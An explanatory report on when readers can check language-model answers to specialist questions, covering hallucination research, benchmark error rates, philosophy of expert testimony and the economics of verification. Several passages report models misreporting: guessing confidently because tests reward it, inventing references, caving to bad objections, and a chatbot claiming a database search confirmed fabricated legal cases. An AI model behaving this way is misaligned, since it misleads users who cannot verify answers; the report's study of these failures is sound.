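# Relying on language models for specialist scholarship: when users can check the answers and when they cannot

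## What a reader has to check in a scholarly answer

People now ask large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions they used to take to a specialist or a library, such as what the trials show about a drug, whether a proof holds, or who drew up a medieval charter. The answers are fluent and often include references, but some are wrong. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes as plausible but nonfactual content, often with no sign that the model made it up. In everyday matters, users usually discover the error soon, for example when they arrive at a restaurant and find it shut. In scholarship, they may never discover it, because telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one can require the knowledge they were asking for.

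### Four checks

Here is a schematic answer to a medical question, with letters in place of names:

> Treatment A cuts relapses of disease B by about a third, as X and Y showed in a 2019 trial. Most late deaths from B follow a relapse, so A should reduce late deaths as well.

A scholarly answer has a specialist claim, a citation and a line of reasoning. A reader deciding whether to believe it has four things to check. This division is the report's own, and other writers divide them differently.

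The existence check establishes whether X and Y published any such trial. Anyone with a search engine can usually do it in a minute or two without knowing anything about disease B. If the trial does not exist, the citation is fabricated and provides no support for the claim, though the claim might still be true.

The support check means reading the trial to see whether it reports a cut of a third, in this disease, in patients like the ones in question. The reader needs the full text, which may require a subscription, and enough of the field's vocabulary to find the right number and see what it refers to. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made up of answers with citations, gives an example of a claim that passes the first check and fails this one. The claim described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering time-sensitive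 knowledge. SimpleQA exists and the citation was accurate, but its makers had required answers that do not change over time. For the same project, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check a little over 120 claims from ten answers, since they had to understand the papers first, and they still disagreed about the content of roughly one claim in thirteen.

To check soundness, the reader judges whether the conclusion after the word "so" follows from the facts before it. Both facts in the schematic answer could be right and the conclusion still wrong. For example, A might prevent only mild relapses, which are never fatal, or it might have fatal side effects. The reader may not need a library to see this, but does need training in the relevant kind of argument, whether that is trial statistics, algebra or the criticism of historical sources. The check can take a minute or, for a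 long proof, months. In mathematics, a proof checker, a program that mechanically verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, can do part of this work.

The remaining check, the standing check, is whether the claim is complete, current and accepted in its field. For example, a larger trial in 2023 may have found no effect, or clinicians may have dropped A for something better. A reader can't tell from the answer's text or its one reference what has been left out. Specialists who follow the literature may need only seconds to make this check, because they have already spent years reading it. Lay readers can partly check by looking for a recent review article or asking somebody.

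### Reliance, trust and who counts as a specialist

Reliance means acting on a model's answer, such as by changing a prescription, printing a date, or using a lemma from the model to prove the next one. Trust is an attitude towards the answer. A person can have one without the other, as when a student with an essay due in an hour copies out a reference that looks doubtful. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the answers are right. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones.

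A user whose trust in a model is well calibrated can still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right on some topic, and a user who cannot check any of them has 90% confidence in each. That confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if the user accepts all 100 answers, ten of them will be wrong. Accepting 90 at random is worse, because on average the user still accepts nine wrong answers and also rejects nine right ones. Only a check that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones can reduce both kinds of error at once.

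Whether a person can make that check depends on the question. A number theorist who asks about medieval land law is a lay reader, and a historian of modern diplomacy is too, for many purposes. Intelligence and a search engine only partly make up for a lack of expertise. The page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives human results for GPQA, a separate set of hard science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. The experts' score shows that specialists get things wrong too.

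Some of the four checks are probably harder than others to do outside one's own field. A physician can read a trial from another branch of medicine and find the number an answer cites, but may not know that nobody in that branch has believed the trial since 2023.

### Why wrong answers look right

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, developers fit the model to a huge body of text so that it produces wording likely to appear in such text. Likely text is often true, but not always. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, year and university. None of the titles or years was correct, but every title would have suited a thesis in Kalai's field, machine learning, so a reader from outside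 the field would have no basis for choosing among them.

The same paper has a lower bound on errors of this sort. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge of single statements, which accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability and otherwise rejects it. They then imagine testing this judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half errors drawn at random. Write err for the share of errors in what the model produces, and err_IIV for the share of statements that the judge gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

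err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. For somebody's birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the ratio is tiny. If the birthday never occurred in the training text, no pattern helps, the judge does little better than a coin toss, and the bound climbs towards 1. A program that always replies "I don't know" escapes, but only because it does not fit the text at all.

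A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a pretrained model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthday facts. The number of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a standard clue to how many the sample has missed. Much of specialist scholarship is like birthdays, because the shelf mark of a manuscript or the exact hypotheses of a lemma may appear in only one paper and be impossible to work out from anything else.

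In the second stage, developers tune the model with human ratings and tests. Human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the reward model, a program that stands in for the raters during tuning, learns the same preference. Raters also like answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

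Tests also encourage models to guess. Under the usual marking, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" however small p is. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, and would beat "I don't know" only when p exceeded one half. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams, and want the makers of the main benchmarks to change the marking. They also cite evidence that tuning reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, though an ordinary reader has some chance of catching those errors.

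Some people also make the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable. Cossio sets out the proof, which constructs, for any computable model, a "truth" that differs from the model's output on infinitely many inputs. Under that definition, any mismatch counts as hallucination, even an honest "I don't know". The theorem also gives no rate, so it has little bearing on how often a historian will get a false date.

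The wording of an answer helps a reader only a little in judging whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), once in full and once with the key name or object removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but wording scored only 0.56 as a way of telling right answers from wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The System Hallucination Scale* points to evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If so, part of the problem is that models don't express this uncertainty in their answers.

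### What retrieval changes

In retrieval, the system turns the question into search queries, collects web pages or papers, and puts passages from them in the model's input. The model then uses these passages to write its answer, usually with links to the sources. A reader can click a link to check that the source exists, then read it to check that it supports the claim.

In HalluHard, web search reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than it reduced claims that their sources did not support. Fan and colleagues built research questions from the abstracts of papers, half little cited and half very well known, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. Without web search, 28.1% of the claims from GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode failed because of the reference, and 73.8% failed because the source did not support the content. Search reduced these rates to 6.4% and 51.6%.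 For Claude Opus 4.5, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Newer models have replaced both, and some of the failures occurred because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so these failure rates should not be taken as current. Search removed about four fifths of the failures that anyone can catch, but far fewer of those that take an afternoon's reading to find. A user who only checked that the links worked would have found almost no problems.

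A faithful summary of a real paper can still be wrong, because the paper may be mistaken or the search may have missed a later paper that refuted it. Retrieving a recent review can help the reader judge whether specialists accept the paper's claims, but the reader still has to know whether it is the right review and work through the reasoning.

### Error rates on specialist questions in late 2026

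Sadi and colleagues compared specialist and general questions within one test. The five models they tested answered 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones wrongly, with a gap of 21 to 25 percentage points in every model. Both figures are somewhat unreliable as estimates of the error rates users would see. Half the prompts lacked the name or object they were about, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or set it to its lowest level. Over half of the "specialist" items also came from TruthfulQA, which tests commonly believed falsehoods rather than obscure scholarship.

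The evidence that obscurity itself causes the errors is mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rare in their training data, and reports that they behave much the same way towards concepts that do not exist. Fan and colleagues, however, found that models often declined questions about invented papers and artworks but gave wrong answers about real, little-known ones, perhaps because a few mentions in the training text are enough to make a guess worthwhile. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models for the identification codes of medical concepts and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a concept's frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and the rate of invented codes. But a code is an arbitrary string of digits, and even a common disease may well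 have one that people rarely write out.

The strongest models do better than the five in the Sadi study, but they differ greatly in how they fail. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in fields that include law, health, the sciences and the humanities. Its net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. At its release in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, 68%, but its net score is 46 because it also gives more wrong answers than Gemini.

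If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or half answered. Carbon's "hallucination rate" of 11% is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Combined with its net score, this implies that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left more than a third without a full answer. A user who cannot check the answers needs to know how often a definite answer is false, which is roughly one time in four for Fable and one in fourteen for Carbon. A user who can check might still prefer Fable because it gives more right answers.

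Rates for less specialised use look much lower, but the evidence for them is weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, against 12.2% for its predecessor (The Next Web, 2026). Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, and had kept changing them after that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns that error rates on such cases are expected to be far higher than in ordinary use. None of these sources reports results on general questions matched to the specialist ones in AA-Omniscience, so the gap between 2% and 22% does not measure how much specialisation raises the error rate.

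## Theory: when it is reasonable to rely on an answer one cannot check

A reader who knows that about one definite answer in fourteen is false still has to decide what to do with a particular answer. Philosophers studied this problem with human experts for decades before chatbots existed, and much of what they found also applies to language models. They say less about how much effort to put into checking an answer. Simple arithmetic helps a lot with that decision, which depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how long a check would take.

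### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs but not all of them, and he may never be able to assess the evidence for some. He struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, so he doubts that he could ever follow the case for relativity.

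Hardwig considers two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim p, while B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe p too, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, judge its merits or understand it. Anyone who denies this has to call a large share of the beliefs in any complex society irrational, and to accept that people become less rational as their society learns more.

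B's reasons, though, are about A and whether A has done the work that the question requires. They add nothing to the case for p itself. So a chain of such appeals, in which B relies on C and C relies on A, has to end with someone who has the evidence for p.

Hardwig argues that thinking for oneself is therefore sometimes irrational. People who insisted on their own judgement in everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A lay person may put an objection to an expert, but has to let the expert decide whether it is a good one. However, a lay person may refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to lay people than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly. Where the best experts disagree, a lay person can only suspend judgement or pick a side on grounds that are not rational.

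Specialists are in the same position much of the time. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 more analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig adds that most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority. On that view, a claim supported only by a fabricated reference has no authority behind it.

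For Hardwig, A is an expert because A has inquired at length into the question, whether or not A turns out to be right. A language model in A's place that produces a date for a charter from patterns in text has not inquired into the charter. Some historian whose work is in the training text may have done so, but the user can't tell which historian, or whether the date came from any historian at all. The three titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation, for example, had no human source. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a text-trained model as inheriting the artifacts of testimony without the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than the identity of sources or their exact wording. A correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist fits that prediction well. Retrieval restores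 part of the chain, because a link leads to a person who may hold the evidence.

The formula can also apply to a testing organisation. B may have good reasons to believe that the organisation has good reasons to believe that a model answers nine in ten questions of this kind correctly. This is a legitimate second-hand reason to believe something about the model's overall accuracy on such questions, but B wants to know whether one particular answer is correct.

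Hardwig also notes that a lay person who consults a lesser expert instead of a greater one still gets an opinion better than their own. Something similar is often true of models. A lay reader who had to guess about a drug interaction would do better to rely on a model that is right two times in three. But lay readers seldom have to guess, because they can wait or ask someone. They can't decide whether to do so just by comparing the model's answer with their own unaided opinion.

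### Five kinds of evidence, tried on a model

If B needs good reasons for relying on A, where does B get them? The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) poses a modern version, in which a novice with no usable opinion on the subject has to decide which of two disagreeing apparent experts to believe. Much of what the experts say is esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true, but some of it is exoteric, meaning that anyone can. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the experts' credentials and ratings by other experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

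A novice can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because the premises are esoteric. But if one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, Goldman takes this as some sign that the first has greater expertise. He is much more wary of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

With a language model this evidence nearly disappears. Its replies are quick and smooth on every subject, even when they are wrong. Magnus makes the same point about style in *On trusting chatbots*. Someone who writes like a physicist has probably spent time around physics, which is a reason to give their account of a new particle some credence. A chatbot can write like a physicist without any such experience. Cross-examining it doesn't help much either. Hardwig's expert judges whether a lay person's objections are sound, but a model tuned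 to please its raters may give in to a bad objection as readily as to a good one. Magnus recalls the two American lawyers fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that a search of legal databases had confirmed them, though it had no access to any such database.

On agreement, Goldman has some mathematics. Suppose the novice starts undecided about a hypothesis H, and expert X is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H takes the novice from 50% to 80%. Expert Y then turns out to believe H as well. Y's opinion multiplies the novice's odds by

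P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is as good as X and worked independently, this ratio is also four, and the novice's confidence rises to about 94%. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, and the novice stays at 80%. If Y follows X only 40% of the time, regardless of whether X is right, Y's agreement still adds nothing. So agreement among several experts is better evidence than one expert's opinion only to the extent that they would have noticed one another's mistakes. Models trained on much the same text may not meet this condition.

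Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle about dependent opinions holds in general. He thinks the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. The argument has at least one worrying gap, because a novice who is unsure how good an expert is may learn something from the fact that careful people chose to follow that expert.

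Credentials are an indirect form of expert agreement, since a degree records that established experts examined the holder and were satisfied. They also work because people who pass a medical examination can usually do much that it does not test. That inference is weaker for a model, which can do very well on examination questions and then invent a reference. Some credentials are only for show. Finn and Khosrowi report in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* that, in a live demonstration at the US National Archives, a pilot chatbot's replies described it as an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some archivists. They add that warnings about inaccuracy may not help users much, because people who ask such questions often lack the independent information needed to notice a mistake.

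A source's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The company that sells a language model has a financial interest in it and often publishes its accuracy figures. OpenAI has repeatedly changed its own hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason to look for rates measured by someone else. Lay readers can also test whether a model tends to agree with them by asking the question again from the opposite side and seeing whether the answer changes.

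The last kind of evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best the novice has. Novices can use it even though they lack the expertise to judge many past answers, because some esoteric claims later become exoteric, meaning that non-experts can check them. In 2000, when Goldman was writing, an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such things right must have some special way of knowing, and the novice can recognise this without sharing it. Novices can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work. Once they have verified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to believe the people whom those experts trained or recommend.

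How well users can judge a model's answers by visible results depends on the field. They can see whether code runs or a forecast comes true, and a proof checker can verify a proof written in a formal language. But non-specialists will never be able to see for themselves who drew up a medieval charter, and a patient's recovery doesn't show that a treatment worked, since the patient might have recovered anyway.

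Magnus doubts that anyone could state a chatbot's reliability. He argues that a single percentage of true outputs would make no sense, because the figure changes with the chatbot, the topic and the phrasing of the question, and developers keep altering the product between conversations. When a notorious wrong answer disappears, the chatbot may have improved in general, or the developers may have fixed only that answer. His doubt now looks too pessimistic, because testers publish error rates for named versions of models on thousands of specialist questions, a longer record than most patients could get for their doctor. But he is right that reliability varies, so a user still has to decide which test resembles their question.

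Users also keep their own record of how often a model is right, but it is likely to be too favorable because they count every error they miss as a correct answer. If a model gets 10% of answers wrong and a reader catches one error in five, the reader will put its error rate at 2%.

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's tests fail in much this way for human experts too. He thinks the tests are good but that using them well takes expertise. In a debate about the climate, a prepared industry advocate will often look better than a scientist. Novices also cannot judge whether a consensus is independent, because scientists defer to one another all the time, mostly for good reason, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they defer too much. According to Levy, people can still use the tests to extend trust from sources they already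 trust to new ones. If he is right, a patient with a good doctor and a decent textbook can use the tests to form a fair opinion of a model. A patient with neither is less able to do this, and is also more likely to be asking the model.

### Whether a model can testify

Goldman's tests treat the model as a kind of witness, but many philosophers deny that it can be one. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this denial: a testifier must intend to tell somebody something, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible person, and must be something people can trust. In the demanding sense of trust meant here, people trust only those who could betray them, which excludes objects such as bridges.

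The second assumption matters most for scholarship, and Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop it furthest. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, has not really asserted it. They argue that a machine can't assert anything because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does, and that its output gives people no reason to believe or do anything unless at least one human accepts responsibility for it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that assertion requires the ability to transmit knowledge, which current models lack.

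Automated railway announcements are a problem for the strict view. In a 2023 talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group*, Elizabeth Fricker classed the utterances of Siri, satnavs and ChatGPT as "fake testimony", as she had earlier classed automated announcements on station platforms. But Freiman reports that Fricker also grants that a passenger who learns the voice is automated has no less reason to believe it. Fake testimony can therefore be a good basis for belief. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that someone at the railway company entered the times and answers for them. That reply counts against relying on the model about the charter, because nobody at the company that made the model has looked into the charter, and the National Library of Luxembourg's chatbot carries a small-print warning that it may be inaccurate.

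Other accounts start from reliability and leave responsibility aside. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. It calls for developers to demonstrate competence and make outputs open to refutation. Marchal, Chan and colleagues work at Google, an interest to weigh under Goldman's fourth test. *Credible LLMs*, a University of Stuttgart talk by Jörg Löschke, likewise proposes judging models by their credibility and dropping the question of whether they are trustworthy. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) calls AI systems "pseudoexperts" and treats choosing among them as parallel to choosing among human experts.

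Freiman's solution is a new category, "AI-testimony", for output that makes a claim, reaches the hearer with no other human directly involved, and comes across much like a human's words. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* also defends the idea and argues that an earlier halfway category, "quasi-testimony", was unnecessary.

Whether a model's answer counts as testimony does little to settle whether a user should believe it. People reasonably rely on barometers, which do not testify, and a model that does testify may still be unreliable. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) offers a more useful criterion by adapting the philosopher Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who is competent and also gives the person asking some detectable sign of whether to rely on them. The second condition is currently hard for models to meet because the hedges in their answers are a poor guide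 to error.

Responsibility does matter in practice, because a professor who gives out wrong dates loses standing and so has a reason to say "I don't know", whereas most tests of models reward guessing. It also matters once a person passes the answer on. Most of what people tell one another is hard to verify, as the forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* points out, so listeners have to be able to take it as somebody's assertion. A historian who prints a model's date under their own name takes responsibility for it, and readers will trust it as they trust the historian.

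### When a check pays

Suppose the reader has some idea of how often a model is wrong. Whether to check an answer then depends on four quantities: the chance q that the answer is wrong; the loss L from accepting a wrong answer; the time, effort or money c that a check takes, in the same units as L; and the chance d that the check catches an error if there is one. Assume for now that the check never rejects a right answer, and that an error does no harm once the reader has caught it.

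A reader who accepts without checking expects to lose qL. A reader who checks pays c for certain, and still loses L whenever the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to c + q(1 − d)L. Checking is the better choice when

q × d × L > c

Suppose q = 0.1, L = 100 and c = 5, which are made-up numbers, with L and c in the same units of time and trouble. A specialist who catches nine errors in ten has d = 0.9, so checking prevents an expected loss of 9 and is worth the 5 units it takes. For a lay reader with d = 0.2, checking prevents an expected loss of only 2, so it isn't worthwhile. The lay reader will probably also take longer over the same paper, which raises c and makes checking even less worthwhile. With the original values, a check that catches fewer than half the errors is not worth making.

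The check also leaves the two readers with very different grounds for confidence. Of 1,000 answers, 100 (10%) are wrong. The specialist catches 90 of those, so 10 wrong answers remain among the 910 that pass, or about 1.1%. The lay reader catches 20, so 80 remain among 980, or about 8.2%. The lay reader has spent as much effort as the specialist and learned little, but may well feel that the answer has been properly examined. If finding no error makes the lay reader as confident as the specialist, the lay reader would have done better not to check.

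False alarms make this worse. If the lay reader also rejects one right answer in ten because something true looked odd, 90 right answers are lost and 810 pass along with the 80 wrong ones. An answer that passes the check then has a 9.0% chance of being wrong.

The four checks in a scholarly answer have different values of c and d. Lay readers are best at looking up whether a cited paper exists, for which c might be 0.5. If one error in ten comes with a fabricated reference, d is 0.1 and the check prevents an expected loss of 1, so it is worthwhile for anybody. When retrieval makes nearly all references real, the same search might catch only one error in fifty. It then prevents an expected loss of 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so better systems make this check the least worthwhile of the four.

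If the model improves and q falls to 0.01, the specialist's check prevents an expected loss of only 0.9. This is less than the 5 the specialist loses by checking, so a sensible specialist stops. All ten errors in 1,000 answers then get through, as many as when the model made 100 errors and the specialist checked every answer. If q falls only to 0.05, the check prevents an expected loss of 4.5, which is still too little to justify it. The specialist then accepts all 50 errors, five times as many as when the model made twice as many errors and the specialist checked them.

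The specialist hasn't been careless, because the expected loss per answer, including time spent checking, falls from 6 to 5 when q drops to 0.05, and to 1 when it drops to 0.01. But this counts only the specialist's own losses. A wrong dose harms a patient, and a false lemma wastes the time of everyone who builds on it. If the loss to everyone affected is 1,000, a check at q = 0.01 prevents an expected loss of 9, which justifies spending 5 on the check, though not for the specialist alone. Journals, hospitals and universities therefore have a reason to require checks that their members would rationally skip. As answers become more reliable, a doctor should also keep checking doses long after it stops being worthwhile to check the date of a conference.

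A lay reader has options besides accepting the answer or checking it. To compare them, we also need to know how much more a right answer is worth than no answer. Suppose a specialist charges 6 to check the answer, and q, L, c and d are the same as in the first example. The table gives the expected result of each choice.

| The lay reader's choice | Right answer worth 20 | Worth 10 | Worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
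| Accept unchecked | 8 | −1 | −5.5 |
| Check it alone (d = 0.2) | 5 | −4 | −8.5 |
| Ask a specialist to check (d = 0.9) | 11 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Decline to use the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking alone is never the best choice here. Asking a specialist is best when the answer is worth a fair amount, and giving up is best when it is worth little. If the specialist's fee rises to 50, or no specialist is available, the lay reader should accept the answer worth 20 and decline the other two. This is the argument for relying on models without checking, and it is a strong one for many people. Someone who can't get an appointment for three months may be right to take a 10% risk that would be foolish for someone with a doctor in the family.

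All of this assumes that the reader knows q and d. Published tests give at best an average q over questions somebody else chose. Lay readers have even less evidence about d, since people who miss an error don't usually find out they missed it.

### Cheap answers and expensive checks

The number of answers has grown enormously because they now take almost no effort to produce. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort once required was useful. Writing a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise, data and months of work, which kept out many people who had nothing to report. With that unintended filter in place, peer review and citation worked tolerably well as further filters. AI has made plausible papers easier to produce without making them comparably easier to check.

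According to Ma, validity, which roughly covers the support and soundness checks, takes the most effort to assess. A specialist can often form a first impression of whether a result is new or important from the abstract and a figure. To find out whether the result holds, the specialist has to trace the argument through methods, assumptions and evidence that are scattered through the paper or missing from it. Every reader who wants to verify the paper has to repeat this work.

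Chatbots make users repeat more of each other's checking because their answers are private. A reader who finds a wrong date in an encyclopaedia can report it, and the publisher can correct it for everyone in the next edition. But when a model gives a thousand users differently worded answers, each user has to check from scratch, and a specialist who corrects one answer helps only one person.

Ma expects better models to help but not to solve the problem, partly because anyone who profits from volume can keep using worse ones. He proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a graph that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that readers can check one piece at a time. This would move some of the work of checking, c, from the many readers to the one author. Another remedy is to restore the effort that publishing used to require. In October 2025 the preprint server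 arXiv began requiring survey articles in computer science to pass peer review before it would post them.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. This is partly true of formal mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the proof but people still have to read the theorem to know what has been proved. The gap between producing answers and checking them is widest where checking requires reading and judgement.

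Few people have measured how much more it costs to check a text than to produce it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to get seven leading models to write 5,880 misleading articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. They then had an AI agent with web search check the facts. For the articles that looked most in need of checking, verification cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing. Some of the articles cited real institutions for claims that the agent could not settle without an expert or unpublished data.

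These ratios don't transfer directly to scholarly answers. The articles were deliberate falsehoods in the style of news, whereas most wrong answers to a scholar's question are accidental errors mixed in with true statements. The range is also too wide for any single figure to mean much. The checker was a program, but the postgraduates who checked claims for HalluHard spent about an hour on each answer. If a model writes an answer in a minute, human checking takes about sixty times as long, and a student's hour costs far more than a model's minute.

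A check can cost many times more than the article and still be cheap. If an article costs a tenth of a cent to write, a check at 169 times that price costs about 17 cents, which most scholars would gladly pay for a verdict as good as a specialist's.

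## Experiments with lay readers

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that the lay reader caught one error in five. Several research teams have measured how well real lay readers do. They show people a model's answers, knowing which are right, and record whether people believe, use or check each one.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that language models' answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, both now old, answered multiple-choice exam questions that ranged from high-school to professional level. A small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions.

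The researchers also measured the models' confidence as a probability. For questions with options A to D, they recorded the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Users don't normally see these numbers.

To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and calculated the difference in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. If people are 80% confident in each of 100 answers and 55 are right, the difference for that group is 25 percentage points. The researchers then averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

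Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and people's.

The models' probabilities scored 0.751 for GPT-3.5, 0.746 for PaLM2 and 0.781 for GPT-4o, while people who read the explanations scored 0.589, 0.602 and 0.592 respectively. The people's scores were hardly better than the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues got from the wording of answers alone, though the two studies used different questions. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not measurably better at judging answers about it.

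People were also overconfident. An earlier version of the paper, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), reports results for 80 people who read the models' ordinary explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions. On average, participants were 77% confident in GPT-3.5's answers and 75% confident in PaLM2's, but the models got only 55% and 50% of the questions right. The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. People who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident on such a set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

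In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and that were long, short or without reasons. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although discrimination was no better with long explanations (0.54) than with a bare statement of about nine words (0.57). The evidence for the effect of length is weaker than for wording, because in the earlier version length generally made no difference for GPT-3.5.

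Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where "not sure" happened to go with a low probability, "sure" with a high one, and so on. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

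A lay reader who knows that an answer is probably wrong may still not know the right one. That knowledge is still useful to someone who can ask a specialist or leave the answer out, but participants could do neither.

People can overrate language models without trusting them more than other sources. In January 2024, Australian researchers gave 199 Americans three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an illustrated encyclopaedia of an imaginary world. Some saw answers from ChatGPT, and others saw answers in the form of the extracts Google shows above its search results. On a seven-point scale, trust fell from 5.04 to 3.39 for ChatGPT's answers and from 4.99 to 3.53 for the extracts, after everyone had learned of at least one wrong answer. The two groups relied on the answers about equally often.

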